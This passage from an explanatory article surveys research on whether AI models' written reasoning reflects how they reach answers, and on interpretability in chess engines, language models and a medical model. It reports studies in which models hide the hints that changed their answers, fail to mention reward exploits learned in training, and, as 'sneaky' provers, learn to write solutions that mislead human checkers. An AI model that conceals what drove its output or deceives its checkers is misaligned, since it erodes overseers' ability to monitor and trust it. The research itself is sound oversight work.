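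In one puzzle, the solver has to return the middle colour in a row of coloured cells. Claude's rule found the colours that appear least often, sorted them by colour number and returned the second smallest. Suppose the row is 2, 5, 8. All three colours appear once, so the rule returns 5, which is also the middle colour. But if the row is 5, 2, 8, the middle colour is 2 and the rule still returns 5. A person looking at the colours would see the same problem in both rows. Claude's rule fitted every example and happened to give the right grid, so a reviewer who checked only the answers would not have noticed the flaw in the rule.

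A similar rule failed on a puzzle about removing the top and bottom shapes. Gemini sorted the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid.

Reading a rule can also reveal a weakness that extra test cases would miss. Another puzzle requires finding the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which works when the upper shapes hide part of a solid shape below. The rule would have worked on every test grid the designers made for the puzzle. It would fail if a thin cross lay on top of a solid square, because the cross fills less of its rectangle than the square does.

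The comparison with people has several limits. The participants saw pictures, so they couldn't have sorted the colours by number, and nobody has tested whether they would take the same shortcuts with digits. The earlier study also collected no rules for wrong answers. If every unclassified human rule were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would rise from 7% to 26%, almost the same as o3's. The true figure is probably much lower, since only 9% of the classified rules were unintended or incorrect.

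In a later test that didn't depend on stated rules, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits representing colours with symbols such as "?" and "&" in puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the better-known benchmark on which ConceptARC is based. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. The model was evidently relying on the digits in some way. It may have been using their numerical order, or it may have been trained on more grids of digits than of symbols. Giving the colours different digits would help to separate these explanations.

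When the puzzles were presented as images instead of text, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Even with Python, o3 produced the right grid on only 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule on 40.0%. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put a shape in slightly the wrong place. A reviewer who looked only at the scores would conclude that the models hadn't understood these puzzles, when part of the problem was that they couldn't see or draw the grids accurately.

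### Matching an answer and causing it

These conclusions depend on the rules being faithful. Beger and colleagues found that the rules described the grids that came with them in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and format. They take this as evidence that the rules are a reasonable guide to how the models solved the puzzles.

However, different rules can produce the same grid, so a model could use one rule, write down another, and still pass this check. For example, "return the middle colour" and "return the second smallest number" both give 5 for the row 2, 5, 8. A match only rules out explanations that contradict the answer. Similarly, a model might add two numbers by one method but describe the one taught in schools, and only examining its internal computation could reveal the difference.

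Even if a model states the rule it actually used, that rule describes only one run. When the researchers gave each model 48 of the puzzles three times each, its rule fell into the same category all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons leave out a cause by adding a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C when given the hint, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Anthropic ran such tests in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so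 greater length does not indicate honesty.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. These figures are imprecise because someone has to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. In related work, Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

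How much a reviewer learns from reasoning that mentions no hint depends heavily on how often the model mentions the hints that determined its answers. Suppose hints determine 10 of every 100 answers, and the model never mentions a hint that had no effect. If it mentions 25% of the hints that did, 97.5 answers come with no mention, and hints determined 7.5 of those. Seeing no mention then lowers the estimated chance that a hint determined the answer only from 10% to 7.7%. If the model mentions 90%, the chance falls to 1.1%. In both cases, a mention is strong evidence that the hint determined the answer.

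Hints are also an easy test, because the model could report the cause by repeating a sentence from the prompt. A model that relies on a faint tint from a scanner may be unable to describe it.

### Removing and replacing the reasoning

Another approach is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, did this one step at a time for maths problems. They slightly altered the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much its confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The second test matters because a step may seem unnecessary only when earlier steps already contain the same information. A step's score is the average of the two effects, ignoring their signs:

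score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 98% to 97% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 60% to 10% when they are not. The effects are 0.01 and 0.50, so the score is their average, 0.255. The researchers called steps that scored 0.005 or less "decorative". On a standard set of competition problems, about 35% of the steps from Kimi-K2.6, a large Chinese model, were decorative, as were nearly 60% of those from the smaller Qwen3.6-35B.

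Some decorative steps are checks, and a person who rechecks a correct sum also gets the same answer. But the models sometimes ignored a check that should have corrected their answer. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers and left a correct check in place, and the model still gave a wrong answer. Other steps clearly did affect the answer. Removing the lower-scoring half of the steps left accuracy largely unchanged, while removing high-scoring ones quickly reduced it. The two kinds of step are mixed together and look alike, which makes them hard for a reader to tell apart.

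In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example included a record of the steps a standard search program had taken to solve a maze, so the researchers could check every line of the models' own reasoning. Models trained on correct records sometimes found a valid path after invalid reasoning. Other models, trained on mazes paired with the records for different mazes, did about as well overall and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

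*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, suggests that the extra text may help because it gives a model a consistent pattern to fit, whatever the text means. In Quanta Magazine, Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the group, compared producing this text to mumbling to jog one's memory. The maze results show that reasoning text can help without making sense, but not that this is usual in large models, which learn from human writing. The sharp losses when Zhao and colleagues removed high-scoring steps suggest that the content of some steps matters.

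Asking a model afterwards what influenced its answer may not get around these problems. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted their own reasoning into models' reasoning traces. The insertions often changed the answer, so the models were using them. But when the researchers asked what had influenced the answer, the models rarely mentioned the insertions, even when these were absurd and had obviously changed the answer.

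### What people infer from written reasoning

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which steps a model's reasoning depends on. They used the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote out for 15 school maths problems. For each sentence, they removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model continue from what was left. If the model's new sentence differed in meaning from the original, the original had depended on the removed sentence. Then 80 people with university degrees answered 50 questions, each asking which of four earlier sentences a target sentence depended on.

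One problem is about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model went on to consider what it should find first. Many readers would instead choose the earlier sentence that restates the facts about James's sprints.

Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48%. Spending longer on a question didn't help, and neither did a scientific education or experience with AI. The most popular choice on each question was right only 40% of the time, so a panel of readers would also have done badly. The model made more difference, with participants scoring 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen-3's.

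Levy and colleagues show that a reader's sense of why the model took a step is unreliable, even when the maths is easy. The result is limited, because they measured whether people can tell how the text unfolds, and someone can fail at that and still notice a mistake in the arithmetic. The sentence restating the facts about James made no difference partly because the model could still read the same facts in the question. Removing "let me break this down" changed the next sentence, but quite possibly not the final answer.

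### AI reviewers and the known answer

A reviewer can judge whether an argument is sound without knowing what caused the answer. Companies often give this job to another AI, and researchers usually test such AI reviewers on questions with known answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examines whether seeing the correct answer helps an AI reviewer check the reasoning.

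The study covered 237 solutions by three leading models to 79 very hard physics questions. Physicists and AI models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. They found that 130 solutions were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer but contained an error. Eight AI reviewers then judged every solution, both with and without access to the correct answer.

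The reviewers' average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 63.7% to 79.6% when they saw the answer. But the gain in sensitivity came from solutions with wrong answers, where a reviewer can tell that something is wrong without reading the argument. A simple program that flags every wrong final answer, without checking the reasoning, would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and raise no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy would be 88.8%, higher than the average reviewer's.

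The most relevant solutions are the 24 with right answers and flawed reasoning. The share of these that reviewers flagged fell from 52.1% to 43.8% when they saw the correct answer, even though their instructions warned that a correct answer doesn't prove the reasoning sound. With so few solutions, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0, so the result doesn't establish that knowing the answer makes reviewers miss more errors, but it shows no sign of a benefit either. Most of the errors were also minor, and only two of the 24 undermined the argument for the answer.

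A second experiment gives much clearer evidence. Seven of the reviewers checked 82 solutions with wrong answers after being told that each answer was known to be correct. The share of solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a reviewer working without an answer had correctly identified the first error. The same reviewer passed the solution in 55% of those cases when given the false answer, but in only 1% when given the true one.

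The reverse also happened. When the researchers gave reviewers a false answer alongside a sound solution, flags rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the reviewer blamed a step in the middle of the argument rather than the conclusion. Those steps were correct, so the reviewers' stated reasons were unreliable.

False answers also misled better reviewers. Anthropic's Fable 5 was the best reviewer when given no answer, with a sensitivity of 72.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. It flagged 83% of the wrong solutions without an answer, but only 19% when given the false one. A reviewer could easily be given a false answer by accident, since the researchers judged the official answer wrong or physically defective for 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely. People reviewing a system that is usually right may show a similar bias.

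It can help if reviewers record a verdict before seeing the true answer and can then revise it. When the AI reviewers worked this way, they located the first error in 41.8% of flawed solutions, compared with 37.9% when they had the answer from the start and 26.1% without it. Recording the first verdict also lets a person see how seeing the answer changed it. Locating errors is hard for people too. In a pilot study, two annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error.

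### The case for reading the reasoning

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects much of the criticism of AI reasoning. He told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would, and that anyone can check this by reading the reasoning behind its 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. He also said that earlier results from Apple, in which reasoning models failed on harder puzzles, were due to a quirk of training that doesn't affect models from GPT-5.5 onwards.

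He has a point about older models. Most of the experiments on altered reasoning used open models, some of them small, and the critics Quanta interviewed accept that the results may not apply to the best commercial ones. But outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning. For the unit distance problem, OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

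A summary may leave out what a reviewer needs. In Young's tests, a keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the admission. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a reviewer should ask for the full reasoning if the developer will provide it.

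Bowen Baker and colleagues offered a more modest defence in 2025, arguing that a model's reasoning can help reviewers catch bad behaviour even when it doesn't fully reflect the model's computation. Young cites a test on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave the same way, their reasoning will reveal more about misconduct than about ordinary shortcuts, which involve no apparent wrongdoing.

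A reviewer should probably take an admission seriously and investigate any rule that looks fragile, such as Claude's rule about the second smallest number. Reasoning that reveals no problem is much weaker evidence that a system is safe, especially if the developers trained the model to get right answers by any method. In Anthropic's tests, models that learned during training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

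### Training models to be legible

Researchers call reasoning legible if a reader can easily check it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model only for correct answers raised its accuracy on school maths but made its solutions harder for people to evaluate in limited time.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how much the reasoning of 12 open models helps a much weaker model. They gave the weaker model longer and longer opening portions of a solution and recorded when it could finish correctly. A solution that skips steps helps the weaker model less. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked second to last for helpfulness. Across all the models, greater accuracy went with less helpful reasoning, but the link was modest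 (a correlation of −0.39). Kimi-K2-Thinking was the third most accurate and ranked first for helpfulness, so strong models can write helpful reasoning.

Kirchner and colleagues tried to train for legibility with a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The two models train in alternating rounds, so the verifier trains on increasingly subtle mistakes. Ideally, the helpful prover's solutions are always correct, and the verifier accepts all of them and rejects every sneaky one.

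Human checkers played no part in the training game, but as the rounds progressed they judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. The method therefore produces a model that is good at misleading people as well as one that is easy to check.

It also made the model less accurate, a loss the researchers call the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the 2024 model's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. They avoided the loss by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer. On 1,024 school maths problems, the solver alone scored 57.0% and the pair 56.9%, while a single model trained in their version of the older game scored 22.3%. Kim and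 Lee didn't test whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check.

The translator suits problems like these, where a reader can check the written argument by itself. It is riskier for a diagnosis. If a solver detected pneumonia from a scanner's tag, a translator trained in the same way could write a convincing clinical argument for that answer, and the doctor reading it would see no sign that the solver had used the tag.

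## Looking inside the model

If a doctor suspects that a model based its diagnosis on a scanner tag but gave a convincing clinical argument for it, asking for a better argument won't help. Interpretability researchers can instead examine the numbers that the network computes between the X-ray and the diagnosis. Each layer of the network turns one long list of numbers into another, and these lists make up the network's internal state. Nobody chooses what the numbers mean, so researchers have to work it out by comparing them across many inputs, or by changing some and observing the effect on the output.

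When a model uses an unfamiliar strategy, researchers look inside it hoping to find an idea that people could learn and test, or a fault that they could correct. Researchers have had some success with both, especially in chess engines.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many human chess concepts in its internal state (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack. They reported this work in the 2023 preprint that described AlphaZero's surprising queen retreat, and then in the published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

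They began with positions where a stronger and a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero preferred different moves, because the right move there probably depends on something the program learned late. In each position, AlphaZero's search considers many lines of play and chooses one. The researchers compared the internal states along the chosen line with those along a rejected line, and looked for a direction that separates them. A direction is a list of weights, one for each number in the internal state. Multiplying every number by its weight and adding the results gives a score, written v·z for weights v and state z. The researchers wanted the solution to

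minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the states after t moves of the chosen and the rejected line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs. Keeping this sum small leaves most weights at zero, so the direction depends on only a few numbers. (Weights that are all zero would satisfy the conditions as written, so a working version also has to require some minimum gap.)

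Suppose the internal state has only three numbers. After one move it is (2, 5, 1) on the chosen line and (2, 1, 1) on the rejected one, and after two moves it is (3, 4, 2) and (3, 2, 4). The weights (0, 1, 0) give the chosen line scores of 5 and 4 and the rejected line scores of 1 and 2, so the second number alone separates the lines. The layer that Schut and colleagues mainly used has 16,384 numbers, and with that many, a set of weights can easily separate the lines by coincidence. To make this less likely, they added rejected lines that branch off from the chosen one at later moves.

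Many of the directions the researchers found applied to only one position or matched ideas that people already have, so they applied two filters. They first tested whether each idea could be taught. They collected other positions in which the same direction separated the chosen and rejected lines, and took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the early version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

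The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They kept a direction only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than two in every hundred candidates survived. An idea that passes this filter is unusual in human play, as AlphaZero's network represents it, but a grandmaster might still know it.

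The researchers then recruited four grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried four puzzles per idea for three or four ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody told them what the ideas were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Afterwards |
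|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint listed the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44%, or 7 of 16. By the published counts, the four grandmasters together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

One of the ideas involves a move that seems to waste time. In a puzzle based on it, the grandmaster put a bishop on the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, let Black chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakens the defence of Black's king. In one of the lines AlphaZero calculated, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still has the better position, but the same sacrifice would lose if Black's pawn had not moved. The grandmaster initially solved none of the four puzzles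 about this idea, then solved two of the four new ones.

The study is small. The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 ideas, worse on two and the same on three, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but those counts seem to imply at least 0.3. Even so, luck alone is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

The scoring is a bigger problem, because only AlphaZero's own move counted as correct. This may understate what the grandmasters learned, since in the final round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. But agreeing with AlphaZero more often doesn't prove that someone has become a better player. A radiologist who studied the tag classifier at hospital A until she could predict its answers perfectly would then read scans worse at hospital B. Having another strong engine judge whether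 the grandmasters' new choices were better than their old ones would have been more informative.

The grandmasters may also have learned only that the answers tend to be odd. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players who routinely search for hidden ideas, but they had no comparison group to rule it out. They did make such a comparison with the early version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions than from positions that shared an idea. They could have tested the grandmasters the same way by showing some of them AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions.

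### Putting an engine's ideas into words

The grandmasters learned from examples because nobody could describe the ideas adequately. Language models readily explain why a move is good. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tested whether such explanations are sound. They asked the models for motifs, which are features that a position either has or lacks, such as a trapped bishop. The models had to write each motif as a short program so that a computer could check for it on any board.

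The test used 100 positions from master-level games. In each, the best move kept a modest advantage and an alternative lost it. The engine Stockfish played on from both moves to produce more boards. A language model received four boards that followed the best move and four that followed the alternative, and proposed motifs present in the first group and absent from the second. The researchers then tested the motifs on 24 new boards. Eight followed the best move and eight followed the alternative. The other eight also followed the best move, but a later mistake had lost the advantage. Each motif's score was its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

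The boards with a later mistake help identify motifs that fit the examples by accident. In one case, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the two sets of examples perfectly. But the pawn was still there after a mistake by either player had ended the advantage, so it wasn't the reason the position was good.

When Press and Golubev simply asked eight language models for general ideas, the models averaged only 0.079, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 0.031. One of Fable 5's motifs required White's queen to be on d1 and Black's on a5. It fitted all the examples but scored zero on the new boards. A player reading such an explanation would notice that it was shallow, but a fluent sentence about pressure on the queenside might hide the same fault.

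The researchers' own method, BinProp, starts with motifs that work across many games. A language model proposes one motif at a time, and a program counts how often it appears in 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. A material lead, for example, appears in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. BinProp keeps motifs that are more common in winning positions and don't largely duplicate one another. To explain a move, it picks the motifs that best fit the boards that follow. BinProp raised the average score to 0.235 and improved every model's score. Fable 5 rose from the lowest score to the highest, 0.296.

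These scores are still low. Tossing a coin for each board would score about 0.35 on average, because it would get about half of each group right and the score is the lowest of the three. Real motifs probably do worse because boards from the same game look alike, so a motif tends to give the same answer for nearly all of them and is badly wrong on at least one group. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for judging how good an explanation is.

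Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanation to the plain one in 59.9% of 232 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no preference. On questions where at least three quarters of them agreed, they chose the higher-scoring explanation 68.4% of the time, which is slightly better evidence that the score measures something players value.

Even a perfect motif wouldn't reveal the engine's strategy. As Press and Golubev point out, their score measures how well an idea separates good positions from bad ones, not whether the engine used it. That may not matter to a player who wants to learn from a move, but a reviewer who wants to know when the engine will fail has to look at its computation.

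### Checkmates found and then dropped

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, since revised) looks inside Leela Chess Zero, the engine whose evaluations sometimes contradict each other. Leela combines a search with a network that suggests moves and evaluates positions. Most of the paper concerns the move the network suggests without any search.

Earlier research had shown that this network looks ahead. In 2024 Jenner and colleagues replaced small parts of its internal state with the corresponding parts from a slightly altered board, and found that its choice of move depended on information about the move it would play on its following turn. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs that the network represents moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves, although the signal at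 that distance is weak.

Sandmann and his co-authors tested whether the network always uses what it finds. Normally, all 15 layers contribute to a result that an output stage turns into a move. The researchers switched off the later layers' contributions and used the same output stage to get the move the network would suggest if it stopped early. The suggestions improved as more layers contributed. On the Elo scale of playing strength, the network scored 351 with no layers, 1,670 with all but the last, and 2,268 in full. The changes also made sense as chess. In one puzzle, the suggestions shifted from captures in the early layers to checks in the later ones, and only the full network chose the knight sacrifice that forces mate.

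In other puzzles, an intermediate layer found the right move but the full network didn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 difficult ones. In each, the network found the rest of the solution when the researchers played the first move for it. The solution ended in checkmate in 45.6% of them, and about half of those were mates in two.

The look-ahead mechanism was still working in these puzzles. Part of it is a link that carries information from the square of a later move to the square of the first one. In one forgotten mate-in-two puzzle, cutting that link lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network also rated the position after the correct move above the position after its chosen move in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles.

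Something was therefore overriding a solution the network had already found, and the rejected moves suggest what it was. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. To check whether the later layers favour safety, the researchers measured how every legal move changed the position's scores on features such as king safety and threats against the opponent. For each layer, they averaged these changes, weighting each move by the probability the layer gave it. Suppose an attacking move raises the threat score by 40 points and a quiet one leaves it unchanged. A layer that gives the attack a 70% probability averages 28 points, and one that gives it 20% averages 8. In Leela, the later layers put less weight on attack and more on defence.

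A shift that coincides with the override doesn't necessarily cause it, so the researchers tested this by steering the network, which means adding a chosen direction to its internal state while it runs. The direction they added makes the opponent's threats count for less. They applied it just before the final layer and chose its strength using a separate set of 10,000 puzzles. With this steering, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

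Part of this success may arise simply because bold moves often win in puzzles, so making any player bolder will raise its score on them. With steering, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, which merely undoing an override couldn't have achieved. Across the 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 and lost 129. The best evidence for an override comes from steering at a much earlier layer. In the forgotten puzzles that this recovered, about three quarters of the improvement appeared only at the final layer, as if the steering had mainly weakened the last step. Sandmann and colleagues say they haven't worked out how the network implements its preference for safety.

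In a real game, Leela also searches. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which the engine played the correct first move. The last column uses suggestions from the layer before the final one.

| Positions searched | Full network | Final layer left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

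Search corrects nearly all the mistakes, so someone reviewing the complete engine could reasonably treat the override as a minor slowdown. A product that used the network's first suggestion to save time would leave those mistakes uncorrected.

Removing the final layer would be a bad repair. The researchers also tested 23,601 puzzles that the full network solves, and without the final layer it found the first move in only 76.7% of them. Leaving the layer out loses about 5,500 of these puzzles and gains about 3,800 forgotten ones. A preference for safe moves is sensible in most positions but fails in a recognisable kind, where safety is the wrong priority. A reviewer could look for this failure by testing the network on sacrifices.

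### How a language model adds

A model can also compute an answer differently from how it describes doing so. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, adds 36 and 59, and found two computations running in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit exactly. If the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only one of them ends in 5, so the answer must be 95.

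When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to add by whatever method gave the right answers in training.

A tester who believed the model's explanation would concentrate on sums that need a carry, since forgetting to carry is the classic mistake. But the traced method could go wrong on any sum where the rough estimate is slightly off. The last digit would still be right, but the answer would be ten too high or too low. For 32 + 54, which needs no carry, the model might answer 76 or 96. The researchers didn't report such errors, so this is a prediction to test.

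Other evidence suggests that such methods are common. Sandmann and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb instead of one general procedure. Each rule may cover only some sums, so finding one explains only how the network does the sums it covers.

### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

An unfamiliar cue used by an accurate medical model might point to something doctors could measure. The best-known recent candidate comes from Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente that reads DNA fragments in the blood. In *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (2025), Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues reported that it detects Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with high accuracy. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*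 (2026), written with Prima Mente, describes how researchers identified the cue it used to detect Alzheimer's.

Researchers first trained small programs, called probes, to predict known properties of a DNA fragment from Pleiades's internal state. The probes could recover the fragment's length and its methylation, the chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active. The probes' success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

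To find out what the diagnosis depended on, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a combination of many features. Only a few features are active at once, which makes each more likely to correspond to something recognisable. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features, all closely related to fragment length, accounted for most of the model's performance. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's.

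Next, the researchers tested fragment length without Pleiades. They took seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. They combined these 11 in a simple statistical model. They fitted the model on 81 people from a study at Oxford University, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from another group.

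| Measurements used | AUC in the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The intervals are so wide that fragment length could be an excellent test or hardly better than guessing. They also overlap heavily, so fragment length's lead over methylation may be due to chance. Goodfire calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model on its *Life Sciences* page, but describes it in the research post as an early proof of concept, which fits the evidence better.

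Fragment length could also be an artefact. For instance, if the clinic had processed patients' blood later than other people's, the DNA might have broken down differently. Goodfire acknowledges that interpretability can't distinguish a sign of disease from a quirk of data collection. Two findings make a quirk somewhat less likely. The 11 measurements still seemed to work in the second group, where researchers diagnosed the disease differently and may have handled the samples differently. Pleiades also represents certain lengths with special precision, including 167 base pairs, the length of DNA that wraps around a protein spool in a cell's nucleus plus a short connecting piece.

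The researchers also tried the combined model on people with Parkinson's and got an AUC of 0.51. They suggest the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, but a model that had stopped working on a new set of blood samples would get the same score. To separate the two explanations, they would need to test the model on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's patients from the same clinic.

In January 2026 Goodfire said that validation in larger groups was under way. Until the results are in, fragment length is a promising hypothesis but not a basis for diagnosis. Interpretability work singled it out from the thousands of signals in blood, and laboratories can now test the hypothesis without Pleiades. If it holds up, doctors could use 11 readable measurements without needing to trust the model that suggested them.

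### How many cases a mechanism covers

Researchers can show that a mechanism exists by changing it and seeing the output change. Showing that it governs every case is much harder. For example, Sandmann and his co-authors cut Leela's look-ahead link in forgotten puzzles where look-ahead was clearly present and the correct move was still the first choice just before the final layer. This displaced the correct move in 29.9% of the puzzles. In the rest, the network kept its choice without the link, so other parts of the network must have been supporting it.

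The same link also matters more in some positions than in others. Cruz sorted puzzles by the squares to which the pieces move. The link was the most important of its kind when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, but mattered much less when the moves went to other squares. A reviewer who had examined only the first kind of puzzle would have described the network accurately for those puzzles but incorrectly for many others.

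Language models are harder to explain fully. The Anthropic researchers who traced the addition said in 2025 that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, it captured only part of the computation. They may also be the simplest prompts, which would make them a poor guide to the rest.

Suppose researchers trace a network's diagnoses of 60 randomly chosen scans and find that every one depends on the outline of the lesion. By the rule of three, up to about 5% of similar scans could still depend on something else. If instead they could explain only the 60 clearest of 240 scans, they would have learned almost nothing about the other 180.

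Researchers who do this work differ in how much they expect from it. Goodfire hopes people will learn biology by studying what models have learned, and for that purpose a hypothesis needs to be right only often enough to be worth testing. Sandmann and colleagues are more cautious about using interpretability to predict behaviour. They argue that finding an algorithm inside a network isn't enough, because competing preferences may override it. Their own evidence is also limited, since they found forgotten puzzles in several versions of Leela but tested the cause in only one. Schut and colleagues searched only for ideas that a single direction can represent, and they expect AlphaZero has others.

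A traced mechanism is most useful to a reviewer for deciding what to test next. If researchers find a direction in a pneumonia network that tracks the scanner's tag, they can remove that direction from the internal state and count how many diagnoses change. Many changes would show that the network relied on the tag. If few change, the result is as ambiguous as it is after removing the tag from the image itself, because the network may be using the scanner's tint instead.

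## Accepting, overriding or escalating a single output

Suppose a neural network labels a hip X-ray as fractured, but the radiologist sees no fracture and no reason in the network's output to suspect one. Tracing the network's computation takes weeks, and she may have a patient waiting. She can accept the network's answer, override it with her own, or escalate the case by getting more evidence, such as a CT scan or a colleague's opinion. The best choice depends mainly on how often she and the network are each right on similar cases, and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

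### The arithmetic of disagreement

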